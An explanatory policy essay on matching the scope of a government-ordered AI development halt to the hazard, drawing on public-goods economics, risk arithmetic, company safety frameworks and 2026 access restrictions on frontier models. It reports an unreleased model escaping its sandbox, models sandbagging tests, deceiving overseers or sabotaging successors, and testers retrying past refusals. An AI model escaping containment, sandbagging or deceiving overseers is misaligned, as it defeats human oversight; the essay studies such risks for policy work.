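# Halting one AI developer or the whole sector: matching the scope of a mandated halt to the hazard

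## What is a mandated halt, and what does its scope cover?

A mandated halt is a binding government order or rule that stops some or all work on an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies can also pause voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Three months later its rival Anthropic delayed training its newest model, according to ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Both companies chose when to stop and can choose when to resume, but a mandated halt would take those decisions away from them. As of early December 2026, the main US federal proposals to create this power are still bills and drafts.

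Three hazards might lead a government to mandate a halt. Outsiders may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A model may escape its developer's control and act against the developer's intentions, perhaps without anyone noticing. And AI-accelerated research, the use of AI models to build better ones, may advance capabilities faster than people can test or secure them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory testing for much the same hazards: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

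### How a test result becomes a trigger

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and training one takes an enormous amount of computing power. The boundary between frontier models and other models is imprecise and changes over time. Amodei would set the legal boundary at a specific amount of computing power, which a regulator can measure before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

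A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the steps of a harmful project and record how far it gets. For hacking, a common stand-in is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta counts reliable, professional-level success on hard exercises of this kind among the abilities that would let a model attack a well-defended company from start to finish.

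A model may score poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely. Further training or better tools can also raise a model's abilities after the test. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had little or nothing in their policies about this. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

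A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which some action is required. In the standard design, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, if a measure of danger reaches one level, then a measure of the safeguards must reach another. If the developer cannot get the safeguards that high, it should stop development or deployment until it can. A halt under this design therefore requires both a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards, and whoever wants to trigger one has to assess both.

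A few thresholds are fairly exact. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is a full model generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research is met if either the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the overall pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and reworded it twice between April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the second condition would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it by the same amount. Most companies are vaguer. They write of "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without defining "meaningful",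 and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds.

A halt tied to a capability threshold is difficult to apply when a developer can't tell whether its model has crossed it. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, it added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. That August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had hacking abilities at the level it calls Critical, and it paused some of the work, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). If a law required proof that a threshold had been crossed, it would have required nothing of either company. A law that applied whenever a developer could not exclude the danger would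 take effect often, and more so as models improve.

An incident could also trigger a halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published later in August, gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the preliminary evidence about Astra and, separately, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike a test, which measures what a model could do under conditions the testers chose, an incident has already happened, and it may reveal a fault in one company's containment as much as a capability of the model.

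### What a halt can stop

An order can stop a model's training, its internal use, its release to customers or the public, or continued access to it after release. Training covers both building the model and improving it. Internal use means that the developer's own staff use the model, often for research, before release or without it. An order could end continued access by making the developer withdraw the model. Companies already manage these stages separately. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate groups of safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

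A company can halt training and release separately, as Anthropic's announcements of November 30, 2026 show. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also suspended the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Suspending release alone would let a company continue training, while delaying training alone would let it keep selling its existing models.

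An order that blocks only a model's release addresses some hazards but not others. It removes most of the opportunity for misuse by outsiders, who need access to the model, unless they steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and that let whoever holds them run it). But the developer could still use the model in-house, and loss of control and AI-accelerated research don't require customers. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to lie mostly in systems that major AI companies use heavily in-house, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety.

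Amodei's proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modeled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. This is a weakness because two of his four risk areas, loss of control and automated research, can cause harm before a model is released. By November 2026 he had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build their own successors. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole both infeasible and undesirable. But such a speed limit would have to govern training and internal use, because the loop would run there.

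In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards. A threshold stops work only after a test finds something bad, whereas this rule would stop work by default until the developer had made its safety case. OpenAI is still writing the framework that would put this into practice.

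### Whom, where and for how long

The scope of a halt has four dimensions: whom it binds, which activities it stops, where it applies and how long it lasts.

The hardest part of a halt's scope to settle is whom it binds. Suppose government testers find that one company's newest model can take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. A single-developer halt would bind only that company and its named models. A shared-feature halt would bind every developer whose models have the same capability, or the same defect if the testers had found a defect instead. A sector-wide halt would bind all developers above some threshold of size or capability, whether or not anyone had found the danger in their models.

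The three sizes of halt require the government to know different amounts. A single-developer halt requires only one test result, which the government already has. For a shared-feature halt, it must test everyone else's models, including unreleased ones, to know which developers to name. A sector-wide halt requires no further test results, only a cutoff that officials can apply, but it stops some developers whose models may be harmless. The right size for a given hazard depends mainly on whether the danger goes away when one developer stops.

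The number of developers a halt covers doesn't determine which activities it stops or how long it lasts. A sector-wide halt could cover only the largest training runs for a single month, while a halt on one developer could stop everything that company does with its models indefinitely.

A government can only partly choose where a halt applies, because its orders generally have force only within its own jurisdiction, while developers and data centres are spread across many. Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they require, so that they do not compete by being lax. An order can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Johnson reported that Anthropic's own delay combined the two, since it was set at six weeks but Amodei could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. A condition follows the danger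 more closely than a date does, but someone has to judge when the developer has met it, and in a voluntary pause the developer makes that judgement itself.

### What companies have already promised

Several developers have promised in writing to stop under certain circumstances, but these promises may not replace government orders. They appear in safety frameworks, which set out how companies will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their own models. Twelve companies published frameworks after pledges at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

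One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy to put development on hold when it cannot meet the safeguards it has set for itself. No company scored above 50%, which means a moderately developed commitment with important gaps.

| Score for commitment to halt | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
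| 0% | Cohere |

The four top scorers received the same mark for different promises. OpenAI promised to stop developing models further at its Critical level, but left open whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic, in the 2025 version that the researchers scored, promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used softer language about deployment and named withdrawal as a last resort. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. xAI committed itself to very little, writing that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

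These scores measure what companies write down, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Meta's promise to stop applies only if its model "uniquely" enables the scenario, so it no longer applies if a rival's model already offers the same dangerous capability. Google DeepMind likewise judges some risks against what is already widely available, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without them. One reason for such clauses is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued. But the clauses make these promises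 weakest when several developers have the same dangerous capability, which is also when stopping only one of them does the least good.

A framework also applies only to the company that wrote it. Stelling and colleagues count six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that signed the Seoul pledge but had not published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. A framework binds even its own author only loosely. A California law, SB-53, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and the company can rewrite the framework. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

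At least two of the four leaders have revised or begun to revise their positions since the comparison. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

Anthropic's change was larger. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with what Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions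 to avoid slowing development*. An insider's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old promise was less firm than it looked because the company had always been able to revise its commitments.

Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, keeps a duty to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither duty covers the case where several developers are closely matched and some are careless. In that case, the company says only that it "would strongly consider"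 a pause. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The argument is about promises more than pauses, and since April 2026 the company has explicitly stated that it may pause whenever it sees fit. In November it did so by delaying training and suspending general releases, but neither step required any other developer to stop.

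## How can one tell whether a hazard calls for halting one developer or all?

How much Anthropic's delay of November 2026 could achieve depended on the source of the danger. If the danger came from something specific to Anthropic, such as weak security, the delay gave the company time to deal with it. If every leading developer was about to build a model with the same abilities, the delay mostly changed who would build it first. A government that orders a halt has to work out which situation it faces, and it can start with the economics of public goods.

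### Two meanings of "non-excludable"

Economists call a good excludable if people can be stopped from consuming it. Richard Musgrave introduced the criterion in 1959, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that a good is excludable if one can "draw a fence around it". Land is excludable, but streetlight isn't, because someone who pays for a streetlight can't keep the neighbours from seeing by it. A public good is non-excludable and also non-rivalrous, which means that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Clean air and national defence are standard examples. A catastrophe is also non-excludable and non-rivalrous, but it harms people instead of benefiting them, so economists would call it a public bad.

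When people call an AI hazard non-excludable, they may mean that nobody can shield the victims. An engineered pandemic, for example, would not spare the customers of careful companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) pursued the wrong goals, the catastrophe would fall on "winner and loser alike". This matters for whether a government should intervene at all. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety.

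Knowing who is exposed to a hazard doesn't help to decide how many developers to halt. Suppose only one company in the world has a model that can design a dangerous pathogen, and no other company is close. Everyone on Earth is exposed, but stopping that one company still removes the danger. Nearly all catastrophes, including those caused by misuse, are non-excludable in the sense that everyone is exposed, so classifying a hazard as non-excludable doesn't show whether it needs a wide halt.

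Whether to halt one developer or all depends on whether anyone can confine the source of the hazard. In the context of halts, a non-excludable hazard is one that other developers will soon produce even if the first developer stops. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies might still deploy dangerous capabilities. A firm-contained hazard, by contrast, largely goes away once the developer responsible stops or corrects its work.

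A hazard that calls for halting one developer can become one that calls for halting all, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that excludability depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who hadn't paid. Cars would stop being excludable if governments stopped prosecuting theft. AI capabilities usually become less excludable over time, because someone else builds the same capability or steals the weights. A single-developer halt that would have worked in March may therefore be nearly useless by December.

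### Weakest links and totals

When several developers produce the same hazard, the value of stopping one depends on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three ways individual efforts can combine to produce a public good. The amount of the good is the total of all contributions under summation, the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule (X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution), and the largest under the best-shot rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' combined work (summation). If the wall varies in height, attackers come over at the lowest point (weakest link). If there are several walls, only the highest matters (best shot).

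The economist Scott Barrett gives modern cases in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions follow summation, since it makes no difference where they happen. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because one country's failure to eliminate it undoes the work of all the others. He puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone.

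AI hazards can follow either pattern. The volume of AI-assisted fraud is roughly the sum of what each model contributes, so halting one popular model removes its share, at least at first. Containing a catastrophically dangerous model is a weakest-link problem. If four developers secure such models and a fifth leaves one exposed, everyone is still at risk.

Halting one developer can be enough to address a weakest-link hazard. Halting the least careful developer raises the minimum level of care to that of the next least careful, so the benefit equals the gap between those two. A single-developer halt therefore provides nearly all the benefit of a sector-wide halt when one developer is far less careful than the rest, but almost none when all are about equally careless.

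Varian also shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more participants join, because each newcomer might be the weakest yet. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found a similar effect when several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on its own opinion, someone will take the step more often than is best. If ten developers decide separately whether their models are safe enough to train further, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all of them.

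This can be remedied without halting every developer. Varian finds that making participants pay for any failure is not generally enough to produce the right effort in a weakest-link system. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay, can do so. For AI, the equivalent would be a safety standard for the whole sector, enforced by halting only the developers that fail to meet it.

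Risk might also depend mainly on whichever developer is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Halting the trailing firm would not reduce the present danger. Halting the leader would stop the danger from growing, but only until the follower overtook it. The leader's existing capabilities would also stay risky until safety knowledge caught up with them.

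### The arithmetic of halting one

Suppose that each of n developers has some chance of causing a catastrophe over a given period, say a year. Call these chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and suppose that they are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer avoids one. The overall risk R is therefore

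R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

This is a probabilistic version of weakest-link reasoning, since one developer's failure is enough to cause the harm. When the individual risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum. Five risks of 2% sum to 10%, while the formula gives 9.6%, because adding the risks double-counts cases in which more than one developer fails.

| Situation | Risk with all five working | Risk after halting one |
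|---|---|---|
| Five developers at 2% each | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| One at 10%, four at 0.5% each | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Five at 2% each, but the remaining four rise to 2.5% after the halt | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The first two situations have similar total risk, yet halting one developer removes less than a fifth of it in the first and more than four fifths in the second, provided the government halts the right one. So even a good estimate of the whole sector's risk can't settle the scope of a halt. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. To decide whom to halt, an official would still need to know how the risk divides among developers.

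In the third situation the halt achieves nothing, because users and money move to the remaining four developers and make their work riskier. Barrett describes a similar effect in pollution control, called trade leakage. When some countries cut their pollution, their industries' costs rise, production shifts elsewhere, and other countries' emissions increase. The analogy suggests that halting one AI developer would make its rivals' work more dangerous, but it doesn't show how many customers and how much investment would move to them, or how much danger this would add.

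When developers are alike, substitution cancels the benefit of halting one if it raises the risk from each of the others by just a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%. The benefit of halting a single outlier is much harder to cancel. In the second situation, the risk from each of the four safer developers would have to rise about sixfold, from 0.5% to about 3.1%, before the halt stopped being worthwhile.

Rivals could also become safer. *Safety Cases* (2024) warns against using a formula of this form naively, because developers who see a failed attempt at something catastrophic will tighten their precautions before the next attempt. The warning concerned AI subsystems within a deployment, but it plausibly applies to companies too, since a published halt order would show other developers where to look for the same fault.

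The table also assumes that a halt removes all of the halted developer's risk, which is true only if the developer stops both training new models and using its dangerous ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable one. State hazard builds up the longer a model is in use, while step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not how long the advance takes. State hazard therefore keeps building up if the halt covers only training.

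The number of developers matters for standing limits as well as for halts, because a limit that looks strict for one company can be very loose for a sector. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that governments could eventually require each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Gan calculates that a constant risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. If five companies each operated at the limit and their risks were independent, the total over a year would be about 45%.

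### When failures share a cause

Hazards at different AI developers are probably not independent, because developers use similar training methods, run much of the same software, and learn from each other's published research. A flaw in a shared method could affect all of them at once.

Take the extreme case, in which five developers each face a 2% risk and either all fail or none does. The overall risk is then 2% instead of 9.6%. Halting one developer leaves it at 2%, and so does halting four. A more realistic case mixes the two sorts of failure. If c is the chance that a shared flaw causes a catastrophe wherever anyone is still working, and q is each developer's own separate risk, then

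R = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

With both c and q at 1%, each developer alone still has a risk of about 2%, and the total for five is 5.9%. Halting one lowers the total to 4.9%. Halting four lowers it to 2.0%, half of which comes from the shared flaw and can be removed only by halting all five. If each developer's total risk is held fixed, shared causes lower the overall risk but make partial halts less effective.

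Suppose testers find that one company's model has learned to deceive its overseers, and that three other companies trained their models in the same way. Officials should then think it more likely that the other three models are deceptive too, even before anyone has tested them. The finding gives no such cause for concern about a fifth company that used a different method. A shared-feature halt suits this case because it would bind the four companies that used the method and leave the fifth alone. A fix found at one of the four may also work for the others, which could allow them to resume.

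### What a wider halt costs

None of this yet justifies stopping anyone else, because stopping them is expensive. A wider halt is worthwhile when

ΔR × H > C,

where ΔR is the extra risk that the wider halt removes, H is the harm that a catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of stopping the additional developers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and that halting four of the five developers in addition to the first would cost $50 billion. If each developer has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, extending the halt from one to all removes a further 7.8 percentage points of risk, worth about $78 billion, so the government should extend it. If the first developer has a 10% chance and the others 0.5% each, the extension removes only 2.0 points, worth about $20 billion, and the government should not extend the halt. If halting only one developer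 would raise the risk from each of the other four to 2.5%, including them would be worth about $96 billion. The government can also make this comparison for each additional developer separately, and may well find that it should halt two of the five.

ΔR has to include what happens after the halt as well as during it. If four developers stop for six months and then resume with nothing fixed, the halt has only postponed most of their risk.

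The most obvious drawback of a halt is that people go without the benefits of AI. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In one scenario, putting safety research first cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, but all of it over the first two. If the regulator has better evidence that safety research works, the five-year loss falls to as little as 4.1%. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements, and they describe one company slowing down rather than a whole sector stopping. Still, they suggest that the loss depends heavily on how a government designs the halt and how soon it expects results.

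A badly designed halt can also interrupt the work that would make it safe to resume. Gan contrasts a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers with one in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. The first adds nothing to safety knowledge, so the next model is as dangerous as it would have been without the pause. The second is harder to enforce, because someone has to check that the research is really about safety. Blomquist and colleagues note that developers can separate some safety work, such as monitoring tools and incident response plans, from capabilities work, but that alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) often requires advanced models. A broadly worded sector-wide order could stop alignment research everywhere at once, whereas a single-developer halt would let it continue at other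 companies.

A developer that slows down for safety already directly puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while society gets the benefit, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* observes. A sector-wide halt adds to this disincentive by treating a developer at 0.5% the same as one at 10%. If companies expect the government to stop them however well they behave, they have less reason to spend money on behaving well.

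Halting one developer can also punish it for being careful, because dangers tend to surface at companies that test thoroughly and report what they find. If the government stops only the company that reported a danger, its customers may go to rivals that know less about their own models, and every developer learns that avoiding thorough tests makes a halt less likely. Governments could weaken this incentive by running the same tests on all developers.

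A halt that is too wide wastes money, delays useful products, and may help developers outside the government's jurisdiction gain on those within it. One that is too narrow leaves much of the danger in place while giving the impression that someone has dealt with it. Officials can lift an order that proves too wide, although they can't give back the lost months, but they can't undo a catastrophe that a narrower order failed to prevent. This is a reason to lean towards the wider halt when the possible harm is extreme and there is real evidence that other developers share the hazard.

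How far to lean is harder to decide, because the numbers are so uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much risk of existential catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, and notes how little agreement there is on the size of that risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25%. The inequality might never justify a sector-wide halt at the lowest estimate, but might justify one almost immediately at the highest. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* concludes that limits on risk itself are more principled than limits on capabilities but harder to use.

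The inequality is therefore a poor legal trigger. It is more useful for showing which facts would change the decision, and officials can investigate several of those facts without settling the probability of doom.

### What an official would ask

An official with a worrying test result would want to know whether the cause is particular to that developer. The most direct check is to run the same test on other companies' models. Comparing training methods and security arrangements also helps, since a misconfigured server is probably one company's problem, while a flaw in a widely used technique probably affects others too. One episode can involve both kinds of cause, as with OpenAI's pause in August 2026. The model's escape from its sandbox may have resulted from a fault in OpenAI's own containment, which OpenAI could repair. The hacking abilities that the company could not rule out in Astra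 look more like the product of general progress, in which case other developers would reach them too.

Public rankings offer some evidence of how soon other developers will have the same capability. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers of large language models tend to improve most in the areas where they lag behind competitors, though they also keep distinct strengths. A lead in one area is therefore likely to shrink but may not disappear. These rankings measure general abilities, however, and a dangerous capability might spread faster or slower. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would catch up in roughly twelve months. Companies within one country may be much closer together.

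The official should compare how far behind the nearest rival is with how long a fix would take. If the fix takes two months and the rival is a year behind, halting one developer is enough. If the fix takes a year and the rival is three months behind, halting one developer covers only a quarter of the time needed, and the rival may build a system with the same problem and fewer precautions.

It also matters whether anyone can correct the hazard. A security hole can be repaired, and the order can make the repair a condition for resuming work. If other companies have the same hole, a halt covering all of them can be short, since each can resume once it applies the fix. A dangerous capability is harder to correct. A developer can put safeguards around it, but the capability often comes with the general competence that makes the model useful. Where nobody knows how to make a capability safe and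 several developers are about to reach it, halting one of them only delays the hazard, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the others are and how fast they are moving. In that case only a sector-wide halt addresses the source, and it is justified only if someone uses the time to look for a solution.

Blomquist and colleagues make the general point that concentrating on individual firms wastes time and resources when the problem needs coordination, as does negotiating international agreements when a single organisation could fix it. Officials will often have to act before they know which of these mistakes they risk making. They can halt the one developer at once, on the evidence they already have, and test the others during the halt. This sequence carries little risk if the tests take a few weeks and the other developers are months away from the same capability. If another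 developer already has it, those weeks are the period of greatest danger, and a short sector-wide halt during testing may be the safer way to begin.

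## Is halting one developer enough when the danger is misuse?

Halting one developer has the best chance of working when the hazard is misuse, because outsiders normally reach a model through its developer's service. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models because it feared attackers would use them for hacking. Two weeks later it examined OpenAI, a rival, and had it hold back a similar model.

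The model runs on computers that the developer controls. Customers send it requests through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can check customers' identities, watch for suspicious requests, ban the people who make them, and withdraw the model. Cutting off outsiders also disrupts the developer less than stopping training, since it can continue its research and keep serving users it trusts. If a faulty safeguard prompted the halt, the developer can repair it and restore access.

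### How misuse gets past one developer

These controls work only while the developer keeps the model's weights to itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but whoever holds them can often undo it. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

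Thieves who copy a model's weights gain the same freedom. Suspending the developer's service doesn't prevent theft, because the weights stay on its servers whether or not customers can use them.

Attackers can also buy access from illegal resellers, who sell the use of accounts they hold. This gets attackers past customer checks, but a full suspension would still cut off their access to the model, because resellers can't sell access to a model that is offline.

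A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Chinese labs have used deception to gain access to US models, trained new models on their outputs, and released those new models with open weights. The original's safeguards don't reliably carry over to the copy. Suspending the original stops the rival from collecting more outputs, but the rival keeps the ones it already has. It can also turn to another company, since any one of several comparable models could be enough.

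A competitor may also reach the same capability through its own research, and a halt on the first developer does nothing about that.

### The restrictions of 2026

On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

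In early June Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected groups. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* notes, so it disabled both models for everyone.

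The department used existing export-control powers because the bills that would create a dedicated power to halt AI work have not passed. It was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed, describing the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

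*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government let trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had added new classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested them, and CyberScoop reports that they also flag more harmless requests than before. Anthropic had also offered the government expanded early access to its models.

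As the controls on Anthropic eased, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its forthcoming GPT-5.6, instead of issuing an export-control order as it had with Anthropic. Officials had determined that the model had capabilities similar to those that prompted the Anthropic restrictions, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. DW reported that an executive order signed earlier that month had called for developers to voluntarily share models with the government 30 days before release.

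OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it may not have been free to refuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware's sources. Altman wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long-term model".

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on June 26 OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations that the government had approved. CAISI ran more tests, and officials met with the company. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the model went public on July 9. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

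### Did the restrictions work, or only follow the capability?

The government's two restrictions dealt with different problems. The order against Anthropic responded to a fault in one company's safeguards, and Anthropic changed them in less than three weeks. If the new classifiers remain effective, this is a fair example of a single-developer halt achieving its purpose, although the order did not quite fit the problem, since a jailbreak works just as well for American users.

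GPT-5.6 was delayed because of a capability that officials had already found at another company. The thirteen-day delay gave CAISI time to test and OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, but it couldn't make the capability exclusive to one company again. The capability may never have been exclusive for long. That April, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured in two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The June order named only Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was restricted when it was about to release a newer model. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 went public.

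The restrictions followed the capability from one firm to the next, but that isn't necessarily a failure. Both companies kept their weights private, could screen their users, and dealt with the same government testers. Under those conditions, restricting developers one at a time can achieve much of what a shared-feature halt would, though later. This approach fails when a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, particularly if that developer is beyond the government's reach.

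Halting access also takes a useful tool away from defenders. More than 50 security leaders signed a letter arguing that the June restrictions would make it harder for the industry to find and fix flaws while other AI tools were already helping hackers, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Tighter safeguards cause a milder form of the same problem. By August, many defenders found that leading models often refused their requests, and OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

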